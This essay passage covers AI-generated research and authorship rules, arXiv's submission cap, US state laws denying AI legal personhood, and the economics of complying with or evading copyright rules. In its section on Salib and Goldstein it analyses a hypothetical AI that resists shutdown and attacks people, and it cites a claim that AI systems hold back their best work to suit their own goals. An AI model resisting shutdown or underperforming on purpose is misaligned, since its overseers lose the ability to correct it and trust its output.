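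The Copyright Office looks at who determined the expression, and patent courts look at who conceived the invention, but arXiv lets a person sign a paper without having had any of its ideas, provided she will answer for it. The medical journal editors' committee also requires each author to be accountable for a paper, but she must also have contributed substantially to the study's design, data or analysis, and have helped write or revise the paper.

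### An algorithm whose main ideas came from AI

Suppose a telephone company wants to connect a hundred towns with as little cable as possible. Computer scientists call the network it needs a minimum spanning tree. They already had a method of finding one whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, but it relied on random choices. On 23 November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gave an equally scalable method that does not, which solved a problem that had been open for decades.

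The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew attention to the statement on his blog.

Stephen Thaler was just as open about how his picture was made, and that is why he didn't get the copyright. Khanna, Putterman and Song didn't take a similar risk, because neither of the two archives that posted their paper requires authors to have had the ideas. If they had sought a patent on something invented this way, a rival could have used their statement to argue that nobody had conceived it. But theorists seldom earn money by stopping others from using an algorithm, and they want people to use it and cite them.

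Other researchers disclose less. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning tree paper, acknowledges that two OpenAI models "assisted with the development of some proofs" and with the writing. A reader cannot tell from this whether the models filled in routine steps or found the central argument. Many authors apparently disclose nothing. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library cites a 2025 report that up to 22% of the computer science papers studied showed signs of AI use. Reviewers read 200 of those papers and found that only 1% had disclosed it. In some of the others, AI may have only tidied the English.

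### Having the idea, checking it and answering for it

A mathematician's name on a paper used to mean that she had found the argument, checked it, and would answer for any errors. Nobody had much reason to separate these roles, because the same few people usually filled all of them. In the spanning tree paper, a machine came up with the main ideas, and people checked the argument and took responsibility for it.

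Until the end of August 2026, the mathematics profession still hired and promoted people mainly for being the first to prove a theorem, according to the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann, quoted in DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on AI and young mathematicians. Hiring committees can learn much less from a list of publications if a machine may have found the proofs. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) therefore want committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination.

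Checking means working through the argument until one is sure that every step follows. This can take great skill, but a signature doesn't prove that anyone did it.

Answering for a paper means correcting its mistakes, replying to questions about it, and losing something if it proves careless or false. In May 2026, arXiv decided to ban researchers for a year if they submit "AI slop", according to Cole (2026) of 404 Media. The penalty works only if a person has signed the paper, because a machine has no career to damage, and only if somebody notices the slop. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes a critic who doubts that arXiv's staff can police so many submissions and points out that arXiv's mission is to share papers quickly, not to check their quality.

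### What early-career mathematicians expect

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 mathematicians from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate. In the survey, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports from the survey's charts that 9% said they had become more likely to stay, and 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent post.

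The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October 2026. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so respondents may have become more pessimistic since. The organisers stress that the survey is informal. It spread through email lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. The main question also treats a drop from 60% to 55% in someone's chance of staying the same as a drop to 10%. Still, every respondent worked in a profession that refuses AI authors, and this evidently did not reassure most of them.

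One respondent explained why refusing AI authorship might not protect human roles in research. A university administrator can give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use or pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc. A rule against AI authorship doesn't change that comparison, because the professor is human and can sign the paper.

Others worried about the work that would be left. The survey asked about "proof digestion", meaning all the work, such as giving talks and writing survey papers, that takes a proof from formal validation to deep understanding by the community. According to DeepTech, more than half would rather leave than make this their main creative task. One respondent found it hard to imagine anyone funding it on a large scale. Another, whom professors had repeatedly asked to check AI-generated proofs, felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker".

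### Two papers a month

Every paper that AI helps to produce also needs a moderator's attention. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris, who announced the cap for arXiv, called it a stopgap while the archive works out what to expect of authors who use AI. SocArXiv, a smaller archive for the social sciences, had earlier turned away most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

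Co-authors can easily get round arXiv's cap by taking turns to submit papers. According to a summary of the terms by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, papers that a co-author submits do not count towards the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns in this way. A group of five can still post ten papers a month, and each further member allows two more. The cap thus makes a human name useful to anyone who produces papers in bulk, even if the named person does nothing except submit them. SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy* (2025) accepts only papers whose authors "are correctly identified", but a moderator would struggle to spot a co-author of this kind, just as a patent examiner struggles to spot a nominal inventor.

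Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap because it ties the pace of published science to how much volunteer moderators can read. In Avasthi's view, work done with AI is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. This is probably true of a careful laboratory, but it is less clearly true of a fully AI-generated paper that one survey respondent needed to understand for a project. The respondent could not understand the statement of its main theorem, and the project had stalled for several weeks. None of the paper's human authors could explain the theorem much better, so they could not exercise the responsibility they had accepted for the paper.

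### Are checking and answering meaningful roles?

There is a good case that the people who check and sign machine proofs contribute something valuable. Someone who finds a gap in a proof changes the result, and few people can follow an argument at the edge of a specialised field. Khanna, Putterman and Song also simplified the machine's work, so their judgement affected what readers received. An expert with a good reputation can also refuse to put her name to a result. One survey respondent thought AI was as likely to increase the demand for mathematicians as to reduce it, since more of them would have to keep up with the machines. Another suggested that AI companies should hire people, whole teams if necessary, to write up their proofs properly.

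In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to check AI-assisted results. But DeepTech cites a reader of the mathematician Terence Tao's blog who estimated that the money would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

Checkers have a weaker bargaining position than their skill suggests, because many will work for free. Academics already review journal papers without pay, and a mathematician who has spent years on a problem will want to know whether the machine's solution is right. *The AI dissenter viewpoint* complains about people who post important counterexamples on social media with no intention of writing a paper, which leaves the remaining work to mathematicians. A company with interesting enough results can probably get them checked for free.

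The supply of people who can check proofs may not last, however. People learn to judge proofs largely by struggling to write them. One respondent said they had asked AI for step-by-step explanations of papers and found it harder each time to work through an argument unaided. If fewer people train as mathematicians and those who do practise less, competent checkers will become scarce. That could raise their pay or lead everyone to rely on software instead.

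### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematicians can already hand much of the checking to Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its own formal language. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. This directly implies the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof took about six weeks and is about 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second for forty hours a week would take more than two years. Members of the Lean community independently compiled the code and confirmed that it passed, but DeepTech reports that people had yet to understand how the argument works.

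A person still has to confirm that the formal statement Lean verified is the Riemann hypothesis. That takes expertise, but far less work than checking the proof. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have begun to write a version of the proof that people can read. Many young mathematicians don't want to do this proof digestion, though some may prefer it to leaving the field.

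An author also has less to answer for when a computer has checked her proof. She can hardly be wrong about whether the theorem is true, though she may still exaggerate its importance or fail to credit earlier work. Authors in most other sciences will keep their responsibility for longer, because no proof checker can establish that a laboratory ran the experiment it describes or that the patients in a trial existed. Readers need someone who was there and who would suffer for lying. But the head of a laboratory can vouch for a great many experiments, so this need could support far fewer researchers than work in laboratories today.

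### The four conditions

Journals and archives generally refuse to publish a paper with no human author. But arXiv's rule requires a person to take responsibility for the paper, and still allows publication if a machine had the ideas.

University researchers need publications, at least while hiring committees count them, but AI companies can manage without journals or arXiv. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science on its own website, and mathematicians paid attention.

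A person can satisfy the rule just by signing the paper. A conscientious author will also check it, which may take weeks, or much less time if Lean has verified the proof. Even under arXiv's cap, ten professors who each submitted two papers a month could post 240 a year without employing any postdocs.

Researchers mostly earn salaries, not royalties, so any reward for putting their names on papers comes through jobs and grants. Professors with permanent posts keep them whether a person or a machine finds the proofs. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* warns that AI could hollow out what mathematicians do while leaving their career structure "superficially untouched". Younger researchers' prospects depend largely on what universities want to pay for. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) urges senior computer scientists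 to decide whether society employs them to create knowledge, spread it, train students or solve practical problems. A university that values teaching has a reason to hire someone who can explain a machine's proof to a class, whether or not her name is on the paper.

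## Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Denying an AI system legal personhood has broader effects than refusing to list it as an author, which only determines who gets credit for a particular paper or picture. Without legal personhood, an AI system can't own anything, so a person or company has to hold the property and sign the contracts, and keeps the money.

No court has yet recognised an AI system as a legal person, as Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. The closest case is Sophia, a humanoid robot that supposedly received Saudi citizenship in 2017, probably as a publicity stunt. Several American states have nevertheless begun to forbid AI personhood in advance.

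### Which states have passed laws

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. It denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but preserves it for companies, municipalities and other organisations that Idaho law already recognised as persons. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, added the part about organisations after a first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that arguably included people and companies.

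AI was not Nichols's main concern. According to Liebman, she told senators that the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared personhood for animals. Her other examples included an orangutan in Florida and a planned robot brothel in Texas. When a senator asked why companies could be persons if other nonhumans could not, Nichols answered only that the bill would not interfere with companies.

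The Utah Legislature's more thorough *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, rule-making agencies, local councils and the Legislature itself from granting or recognising AI personhood. It defines personhood as covering the rights and duties of an individual or any other legal person. An AI system in Utah therefore can't have even the limited status of a company, which is all that some supporters of AI rights want. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, called the law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

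Tennessee's legislators approved their law by 93 votes to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*). Among their reasons for the bill, its sponsors cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). A similar bill passed Oklahoma's House by 94 to 2 but stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky Democrat made the latest proposal (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

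| State | Stage | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | "Person" in state law excludes AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | No public body may grant or recognise personhood |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" in state law excludes AI and all machines |
| Oklahoma | Stalled in 2026 | No personhood |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | No personhood, property or company office |
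| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending in June 2026 | Same list of excluded things as Utah |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | No personhood, and no using AI as a shield from criminal liability |

The North Dakota and Tennessee laws are weaker than the other two because they only define a word. Liebman points out that North Dakota's definition guides the reading of other statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. The original North Dakota bill would have forbidden this for corporations as well as AI.

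### Ohio's House Bill 469

The most detailed proposal, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare all AI systems "nonsentient" and void any marriage to one. Its clauses on business are more relevant to protecting human economic roles.

The bill would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company, and would void any such appointment. It also wouldn't recognise AI systems as able to own or control property, including patents, copyrights and bank accounts. Everything an AI system generates would belong to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it. These may be three different companies, and the bill doesn't specify which would have priority. Nor could it give any of them copyright in a machine-made picture, because federal law governs copyright.

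Under the bill, the owner or user who directed an AI system would be responsible for the harm it causes, and the developer would be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would be no excuse. The bill also covers companies that put a risky system into a subsidiary with no money. A victim could pursue the parent company, but only by proving that it deliberately underfunded the subsidiary, used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or controlled the important decisions while trying to shield itself.

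Representative Claggett told News From The States that he sponsored the bill because he wants courts to hold that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so it will lapse at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it.

The Regulatory Review's article objects that such laws treat the scientific question of AI consciousness as settled and set no date for revisiting it. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. It proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. That seems sensible, but consciousness has little to do with the economic question, since companies own a great deal of property without having any inner experience.

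### Wealth and blame

In *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (The Hill, 2025), Josh Harlan worries less about AI escaping human control than about AI quietly acquiring legal rights. He argues that systems that can own assets and make contracts might become "an economic force that humans cannot easily challenge".

An AI system that owned itself could accumulate wealth indefinitely, because it would not retire, raise children or die. If it started with $1 million, earned 5% a year after running costs and reinvested everything, it would have about $131 million after a century. A person who earned the same return but spent it every year would still have $1 million. Companies can also last indefinitely and reinvest their profits, but their shareholders can vote to take the profits out. An AI system that owned itself would have no shareholders, so its wealth might return to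 people only when it bought something from them.

Refusing AI property rights directly addresses this worry, but not the related worry that a few people who own AI systems might accumulate wealth in the same way.

Others fear that personhood would let people escape blame. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) makes the legal version of this argument. He thinks most countries could make AI systems legal persons, but that none should at present. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Chesterman also rejects the analogy with companies, which Stephen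 Thaler's lawyers tried without success in India, because companies are groups of people whose decisions can be traced to human beings.

Legislators can require insurance from an AI's manufacturer, so they don't need to create a new legal person to carry it. Chesterman recommends something close to this: traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside for possible harm. The argument about blame therefore seems strong, at least while identifiable firms build and run the systems.

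But these laws do not stop firms from using subsidiaries to avoid liability. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer and former federal judge, points out in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that one legal person can own another. Whether the parent company is liable depends, among other things, on whether the two kept their affairs properly separate. A firm can already put its self-driving cars into a thinly funded subsidiary in Idaho, and the state's ban on AI personhood does not affect whether a victim can hold the parent liable. Ohio's bill does address the problem, but it leaves the victim to prove what happened inside the corporate group.

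### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue for giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Their main reason is human safety. They expect companies to build systems that can pursue long-term plans, and some of these systems to have goals that people don't share, because nobody knows how to reliably train AI to have the right goals.

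People would want to switch such a system off, since it uses up resources for something they don't value. The system would foresee this and resist, because it can't achieve its goal once it's switched off. Its resistance would give people more reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The table gives invented scores, with the human score first.

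| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. People do better by attacking in either case, and the AI should reason the same way. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stayed peaceful.

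Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it and has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't help much either, because it benefits the AI only at people's expense, so the AI has little reason to believe they will respect it. The two sides can't rely on a peace treaty, because if one side broke it and won the war, nobody would be left to sue the winner.

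People and an AI could still make much smaller bargains. People might offer computing power for the AI's own use in return for a cure for a disease. A court could enforce a contract of that size, and each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up. Contract rights would be of little use to the AI without property rights, because it couldn't keep its payment. As the bargains accumulated, peace would become more valuable. If trade raised each side's score for mutual peace from 3 to 10, attacking a peaceful partner would mean giving up 10 to get 4.

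Salib and Goldstein compare this to trade between countries, which they think makes war less likely. They also note that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which are powerful and have goals that differ from the public's.

Trade doesn't remove the danger altogether. With the same scores, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it scores 1 instead of 0. Contract rights make a lasting peace possible if each side trusts the other to want it, but they help less when the two sides are already suspicious of each other. An AI system confident of winning quickly might also value victory at far more than 4.

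### The claimed gains from free AI labour

In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein argue that companies will, by default, own human-level AI systems and everything those systems produce. Salib and Goldstein compare this to serfdom and slavery, which enriched the owners and made most other people poorer. They cite a study which found that abolishing Russian serfdom increased industrial output by 39% to 86% and GDP by nearly 18%.

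They expect unfree AI systems to cause similar losses. A system with its own goals has no reason to work hard or invent things if its owner takes all the proceeds. It also can't move to the job where it would be most useful. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic. And a system that can't make a binding promise or pay damages is outside the ordinary reach of the law. Developers would still have a reason to build AI systems if those systems were free, because they could receive a share of the systems' earnings.

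Salib and Goldstein accept that free AI systems would consume resources that people might otherwise have had. In their example, AI systems take half of the economy, but growth is faster, so the human half eventually exceeds what the whole economy would have been without free AI. How long this takes depends on the difference in growth rates. If GDP grew by 3% a year with unfree AI and 5% with free AI, people would wait about 36 years to break even, and many would die before then.

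The serfdom comparison may also be misleading. Freed serfs were people, so their own gains counted as human gains, but freeing AI would benefit people only indirectly. There is also little sign yet that AI needs wages to innovate. The model that supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm owned nothing, and neither did Claude when it worked with Levent Alpöge on the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Future systems may hold back their best work, and Salib and Goldstein argue that current systems already adapt their output to suit their goals. But companies can retrain or replace a system that does so, which a landowner could not do with a serf.

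### What people would have to sell

The arguments in both articles depend on people having something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein think human work will keep its value for "much longer than many expect", because people may remain better at some tasks.

People might find work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI system can earn $500 an hour by designing computer chips, and can also proofread contracts faster than any person. While computing power is scarce, the system should design chips and pay someone else to proofread. Economists call this comparative advantage. Both sides can gain from the trade, but the weaker side may not gain much. If companies build so many data centres that another copy of the system costs $1 an hour to run, and that copy proofreads as much in an hour as a person does, nobody will pay the person more than about $1 an hour.

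A proofreader earning $1 an hour is still trading, but she has no bargaining power and can't live on her pay. People who own land, power stations or data centres would do much better, since AI systems would need those, but most people own none of them.

Salib and Goldstein would address inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems hold them. This might keep everyone comfortable, but it assumes that voters could still tax the richest participants in the economy. The gradual disempowerment thesis holds that voters lose that kind of influence once nobody needs their work. The argument that trade would keep the peace has the same problem. If people have little left to offer, an AI loses little by ending trade with them, and this is most likely to happen when AI systems are most capable.

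Harlan worries that AI systems with property rights would end up with a large part of the economy. Salib and Goldstein, who propose granting those rights, expect the same outcome but think people would be richer and safer anyway. They may be right about that for some decades. But the proofreader would not regain her bargaining power whether or not AI systems could own property.

### Companies that a program controls

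An AI system might get most of the benefits of personhood without a change in the law. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since the mid-2010s that a limited liability company (LLC) can provide them. US law lets the members of an LLC, who own it, decide by agreement how to run it. A founder who is the only member could sign an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, put money into the company, and then resign. The company would still own its money and could still make contracts. The program itself would own nothing, but no human owner could overrule it.

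Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. On Bayern's reading, the founder can write the operating agreement to avoid this, at least in some states. A founder might also try to set up two companies that own each other. No court appears to have approved either arrangement, and a judge could well decide that no legislature meant to allow them. Banks are another obstacle because they generally want the name of a human who controls the company before they open an account.

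Idaho's statute would do little to stop such a company, because it denies personhood to AI but preserves it for business entities. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal the ban because it conflicts with the legal status of companies that operate through AI. The conflict may be smaller than she suggests, since a judge can hold that the company is a person and the program is not, while the program goes on making the decisions. Utah's law gives a judge somewhat more room to object, because it forbids public bodies to "recognize" personhood in AI, but it doesn't list LLCs among the things excluded from personhood.

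Ohio's bill would be a more serious obstacle because it voids the appointment of an AI manager. The founder could instead appoint his cousin, who would approve whatever the program proposes. Like a nominal inventor, the cousin would meet the legal requirement while contributing little. The founder could also form the company in another state, since American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about who runs it.

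Ownerless companies will probably remain rare in any case, because few founders want to give away their money. A founder who wants AI to run a business can keep the shares, follow the program's advice and collect the profits.

### Replacing workers without making AI a person

A freight company that employs forty brokers to match lorries with loads could replace thirty-nine of them with AI agents and keep one to deal with complaints. The agents would negotiate prices and conclude thousands of contracts a week in the company's name. Chesterman notes that American law already validates contracts that electronic agents make, and treats the software as an extension of whoever uses it. The agents would not need legal personhood to do this work, because the company is already a legal person.

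None of the four states' laws would prevent this, and neither would Ohio's bill, as long as a human remained in charge of the company. The bill would confirm that everything the agents earned belonged to whoever was responsible for them.

Denying AI personhood doesn't make AI agents more expensive to use, and it may make replacing people with them slightly more attractive. If the freight company's thirty-nine brokers earned $80,000 each, they cost it about $3.1 million a year. Agents that can't own anything can't ask for a share of that money or leave for a competitor that pays more. If they could, AI labour might cost more, and human brokers would be relatively less expensive. The difference would probably be small, because developers could make more copies until competition pushed the agents' wages down to roughly their running costs.

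Laws about employers' conduct affect workers more directly. California's governor signed several in September 2026, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Employers may not rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, and must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. Lawyers may not hand core work such as drafting briefs to AI. The first two rules would give the thirty-nine brokers a human decision and an explanation, but would not save their jobs. The rule for lawyers reserves work for people whether or not AI is a legal person, and it would apply even to a law firm with no interest in copyright.

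### Which of the four conditions carry over

Unlike an authorship rule, which denies a firm exclusive rights until a person has contributed, a ban on AI personhood denies the firm nothing. A freight company, for example, has the same property, contracts and access to the courts whether it has forty people doing its work or only one.

Firms need legal personhood even more than they need patents or copyrights, but they get it by registering as companies. Registration usually takes a form and a fee, and the registrar doesn't ask who will do the work.

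Of these laws, Ohio's ban on AI officers comes closest to requiring a minimum human contribution. A director who made real decisions about a company that AI otherwise ran would have a meaningful and probably well-paid economic role. But there would be few such jobs, since a small company needs only one director and one person can direct several companies. If the director only signs what the AI proposes, almost anyone could do the job.

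A ban on AI ownership directs the income from AI labour to people and the companies they own, which prevents the outcome Harlan describes. As with copyright, it also matters which people get the money. The thirty-nine brokers would share in it only if they owned stock in the company, or if the government taxed the owners and gave the brokers some of the revenue.

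## The economics of compliance and workarounds

An authorship rule gives some firms a reason to keep people, which a ban on AI personhood does not. How much human work those firms keep depends on the cost of the alternatives.

### A cost comparison

Suppose a company needs artwork for a new board game. The dollar amounts below are made up, and the formula is only an illustration, not a finding from any study. The company has four options:

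- It can pay illustrators *w* = $100,000 to draw everything, and own the copyright.
- It can generate the artwork with AI for *c* = $5,000 and let anyone copy it. It then gives up exclusivity, which is worth *V* = $300,000.
- It can use AI and pay people *m* = $10,000 for the minimum human contribution that secures copyright.
- It can use AI and claim that people drew everything. Someone finds out with probability *q* = 0.05, and the company then loses *L* = $300,000, so its expected loss *qL* is $15,000.

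If the artwork is equally good in every case, the company will choose the cheapest option, counting lost exclusivity as a cost. It pays for full human work only if *w* is no more than *c* + *V*, *c* + *m* and *c* + *qL*. In one line:

*w* ≤ *c* + min(*V*, *m*, *qL*)

where "min" means the smallest of the three amounts. The table gives the total cost of each option as the rule and the chance of detection change.

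| | All human | AI, unprotected | AI plus minimum | Hidden AI | Human pay that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $100,000 | $305,000 | **$15,000** | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| *m* rises to $60,000 | $100,000 | $305,000 | $65,000 | **$20,000** | $0 |
| *m* = $60,000 and *q* = 0.5 | $100,000 | $305,000 | **$65,000** | $155,000 | $60,000 |
| *m* = $98,000 and *q* = 0.5 | **$100,000** | $305,000 | $103,000 | $155,000 | $100,000 |

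With the starting figures, the company adds the thin layer of human work, and illustrators keep a tenth of their former pay. If the law requires six times as much human work, lying becomes cheaper than complying, and illustrators get nothing. The stricter rule helps them only if detection also improves. With *L* at $300,000, the chance of getting caught has to exceed 20% before complying with a $60,000 requirement is cheaper than lying.

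The company will keep all its illustrators only if *V*, *m* and *qL* are each at least $95,000. The law would have to require nearly as much human work as the machine could replace. Cheaper AI would make little further difference, since *c* can fall by only another $5,000. Better editing tools could matter more if they reduce *m*.

Which of the three amounts is smallest depends on the industry. It was *m* for the picture of melting cheese and is probably *V* for background music on streaming services and for much hosted software. It may well be *qL* for patents, because examiners rarely question the named inventor.

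The formula assumes that a thin copyright is worth as much as a full one, and that the company will lie whenever lying is profitable, though many managers would not. It also leaves out every reason to hire an illustrator other than cost and copyright, such as a director's preference for her work.

### If the AI's work is better

Now suppose the AI artwork is so attractive that the game would earn *g* = $120,000 more with it than with the illustrators' version. The company then keeps the all-human version only if

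*w* + *g* ≤ *c* + min(*V*, *m*, *qL*)

In every row of the table, the right-hand side is below $120,000, so the company would not keep the illustrators even if they offered to draw everything for free.

The company may still pay people for the small contribution required, because it can use AI as well. But that contribution could make the product worse. If the illustrators' changes in the third row reduced sales by $100,000, complying would cost the company $165,000 and hiding the AI would cost $155,000, so it would hide the AI. Human pay would fall from $60,000 to nothing, even though neither the law nor the chance of detection had changed. A chemist would face the same problem if her employer asked her to redesign a molecule that was already better than anything she could devise.

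### Can anyone raise the chance of detection?

The Copyright Office's chief economist edited *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), though the Office does not endorse its contents. In the chapter on protecting AI output, the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel make an argument that corresponds to the *qL* term. Applicants have enough reason to report their use of AI honestly only if the likelihood of detection and the consequences are together large enough. If nobody can distinguish AI work from human work, that likelihood may effectively be zero. Courts could look at other evidence, such as records kept while the work was being made, but keeping and checking these would be costly. In early 2025, Reimers and Waldfogel thought it was too soon to judge how well detection would work.

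Cooper is more pessimistic, partly because of the Berne Convention, which 181 countries have joined. Under the convention, copyright arises automatically and governments may not make it depend on a formality. Cooper argues that a country therefore has to presume human authorship until someone finds evidence against it, rather than make artists prove it, and that this rewards artists for keeping quiet about their use of AI. Kristina Kashtanova, for instance, lost the broader registration for *Zarya of the Dawn* after the Office learned of their social media posts about Midjourney. Cooper adds that the people most eager to talk about their use of AI are often doing something inventive with it, while those who use it only to save time have less to say about it and so keep their copyright.

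Some artists could not accurately say which parts of their work came from AI, even if they tried. Cooper describes musicians who meet every week to generate sounds, remix them and replay some by hand. When they want to release the best tracks months later, nobody remembers which parts were generated.

Technical detection has gaps too. Most large social media platforms strip provenance records from uploaded pictures, and a screenshot removes them anyway. A more promising method is for AI companies to store everything their systems generate, so that others can check suspicious texts against the archive. Cooper cites an experiment in which this method caught 80% to 97% of AI-written passages that had been paraphrased, far more than the 5% in the table. But it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written passages, a rate that would mean about 1,000 false accusations for every 100,000 human-written texts.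 A writer can also keep her text out of the archive by running an openly available model on her own computer.

Cooper's conclusion that a rule nobody can enforce is a "paper tiger" seems too strong for a lenient rule. When the human contribution costs $10,000, the game company prefers to comply once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 3.3%, and a resentful former employee or a rival's lawyer might create that much risk. Cooper's objection is much stronger against a demanding rule, the only kind that would preserve much human work.

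Legislators could raise the penalty instead. If detection stayed at 5%, *L* would have to reach $1.2 million for the company to obey the $60,000 requirement. Cooper thinks it unfair to punish artists so heavily for what may be poor record-keeping, and points out that harsh penalties did little to stop illegal file sharing.

Cooper considers it wasteful for a band to learn a generated song and record it without AI, because the law then rewards the labour of copying a machine rather than the creativity that copyright is supposed to encourage. The musicians get some work, but a drummer who reproduces a generated part note for note has little chance to use her own judgement, and another competent drummer could easily replace her.

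### Yang and Zhang's model of protection for AI output

*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) presents the most detailed economic model of the question. The model covers two periods. A regulator first decides how much protection AI output gets and how much AI companies must pay to train on people's work. Creators then choose between working without AI, using AI and producing nothing. In the second period, the AI company may use new human work to improve its model, and creators choose again.

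Each creator has a skill *x* between 0 and 1. The two ways of working are worth:

- by hand: *βx* − *c*ₕ
- with AI: *φβ*[*λX* + (1 − *λ*)*x*] − *c*ₐ − *p*

Here *β* is the share of a good work's value that its creator can collect under full copyright, and *φ* is the protection AI output gets as a fraction of what human work gets. *X* is the quality of the AI, and *λ* is how much the result depends on the AI rather than the user's skill. The last terms are the costs of each method, including the price *p* of using the AI.

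Yang and Zhang illustrate their results with *β* = 0.6, *λ* = 0.6, *c*ₕ = 0.3 and *c*ₐ = 0.05. They chose these values for their charts and did not estimate them from a real market. At a price of zero, as in the model's first period, a creator of skill 0.9 earns 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.24 working by hand. With an AI of quality 0.4, she earns about 0.17 if AI output gets 60% of normal protection and 0.31 if it gets full protection. She therefore works by hand under partial protection and uses AI under full protection.

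Applying the same formulas to everyone gives the share of creators who work by hand when AI companies can train on their work for free:

| Protection for AI output | AI quality 0.4 | AI quality 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 42% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, weak copyright protection keeps over two-fifths of creators, the most skilled ones, working by hand even when the AI is as good as the model allows. This is encouraging for those who hope that refusing copyright will protect human work.

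But the result depends on the assumption that everyone can tell AI work from human work, which Cooper would reject. Yang and Zhang defend the assumption by citing labelling laws in China and California and possible penalties for fraud, and they leave imperfect detection for later research. In terms of the cost comparison, they assume that hiding AI use is never worthwhile.

The regulator also may not be able to choose 20%. Yang and Zhang set a lower limit on *φ* because people can sell AI works that have no copyright. For a generated recording on a streaming service that pays per play, that limit may be close to 100% regardless of the law. If so, only the bottom row of the table applies.

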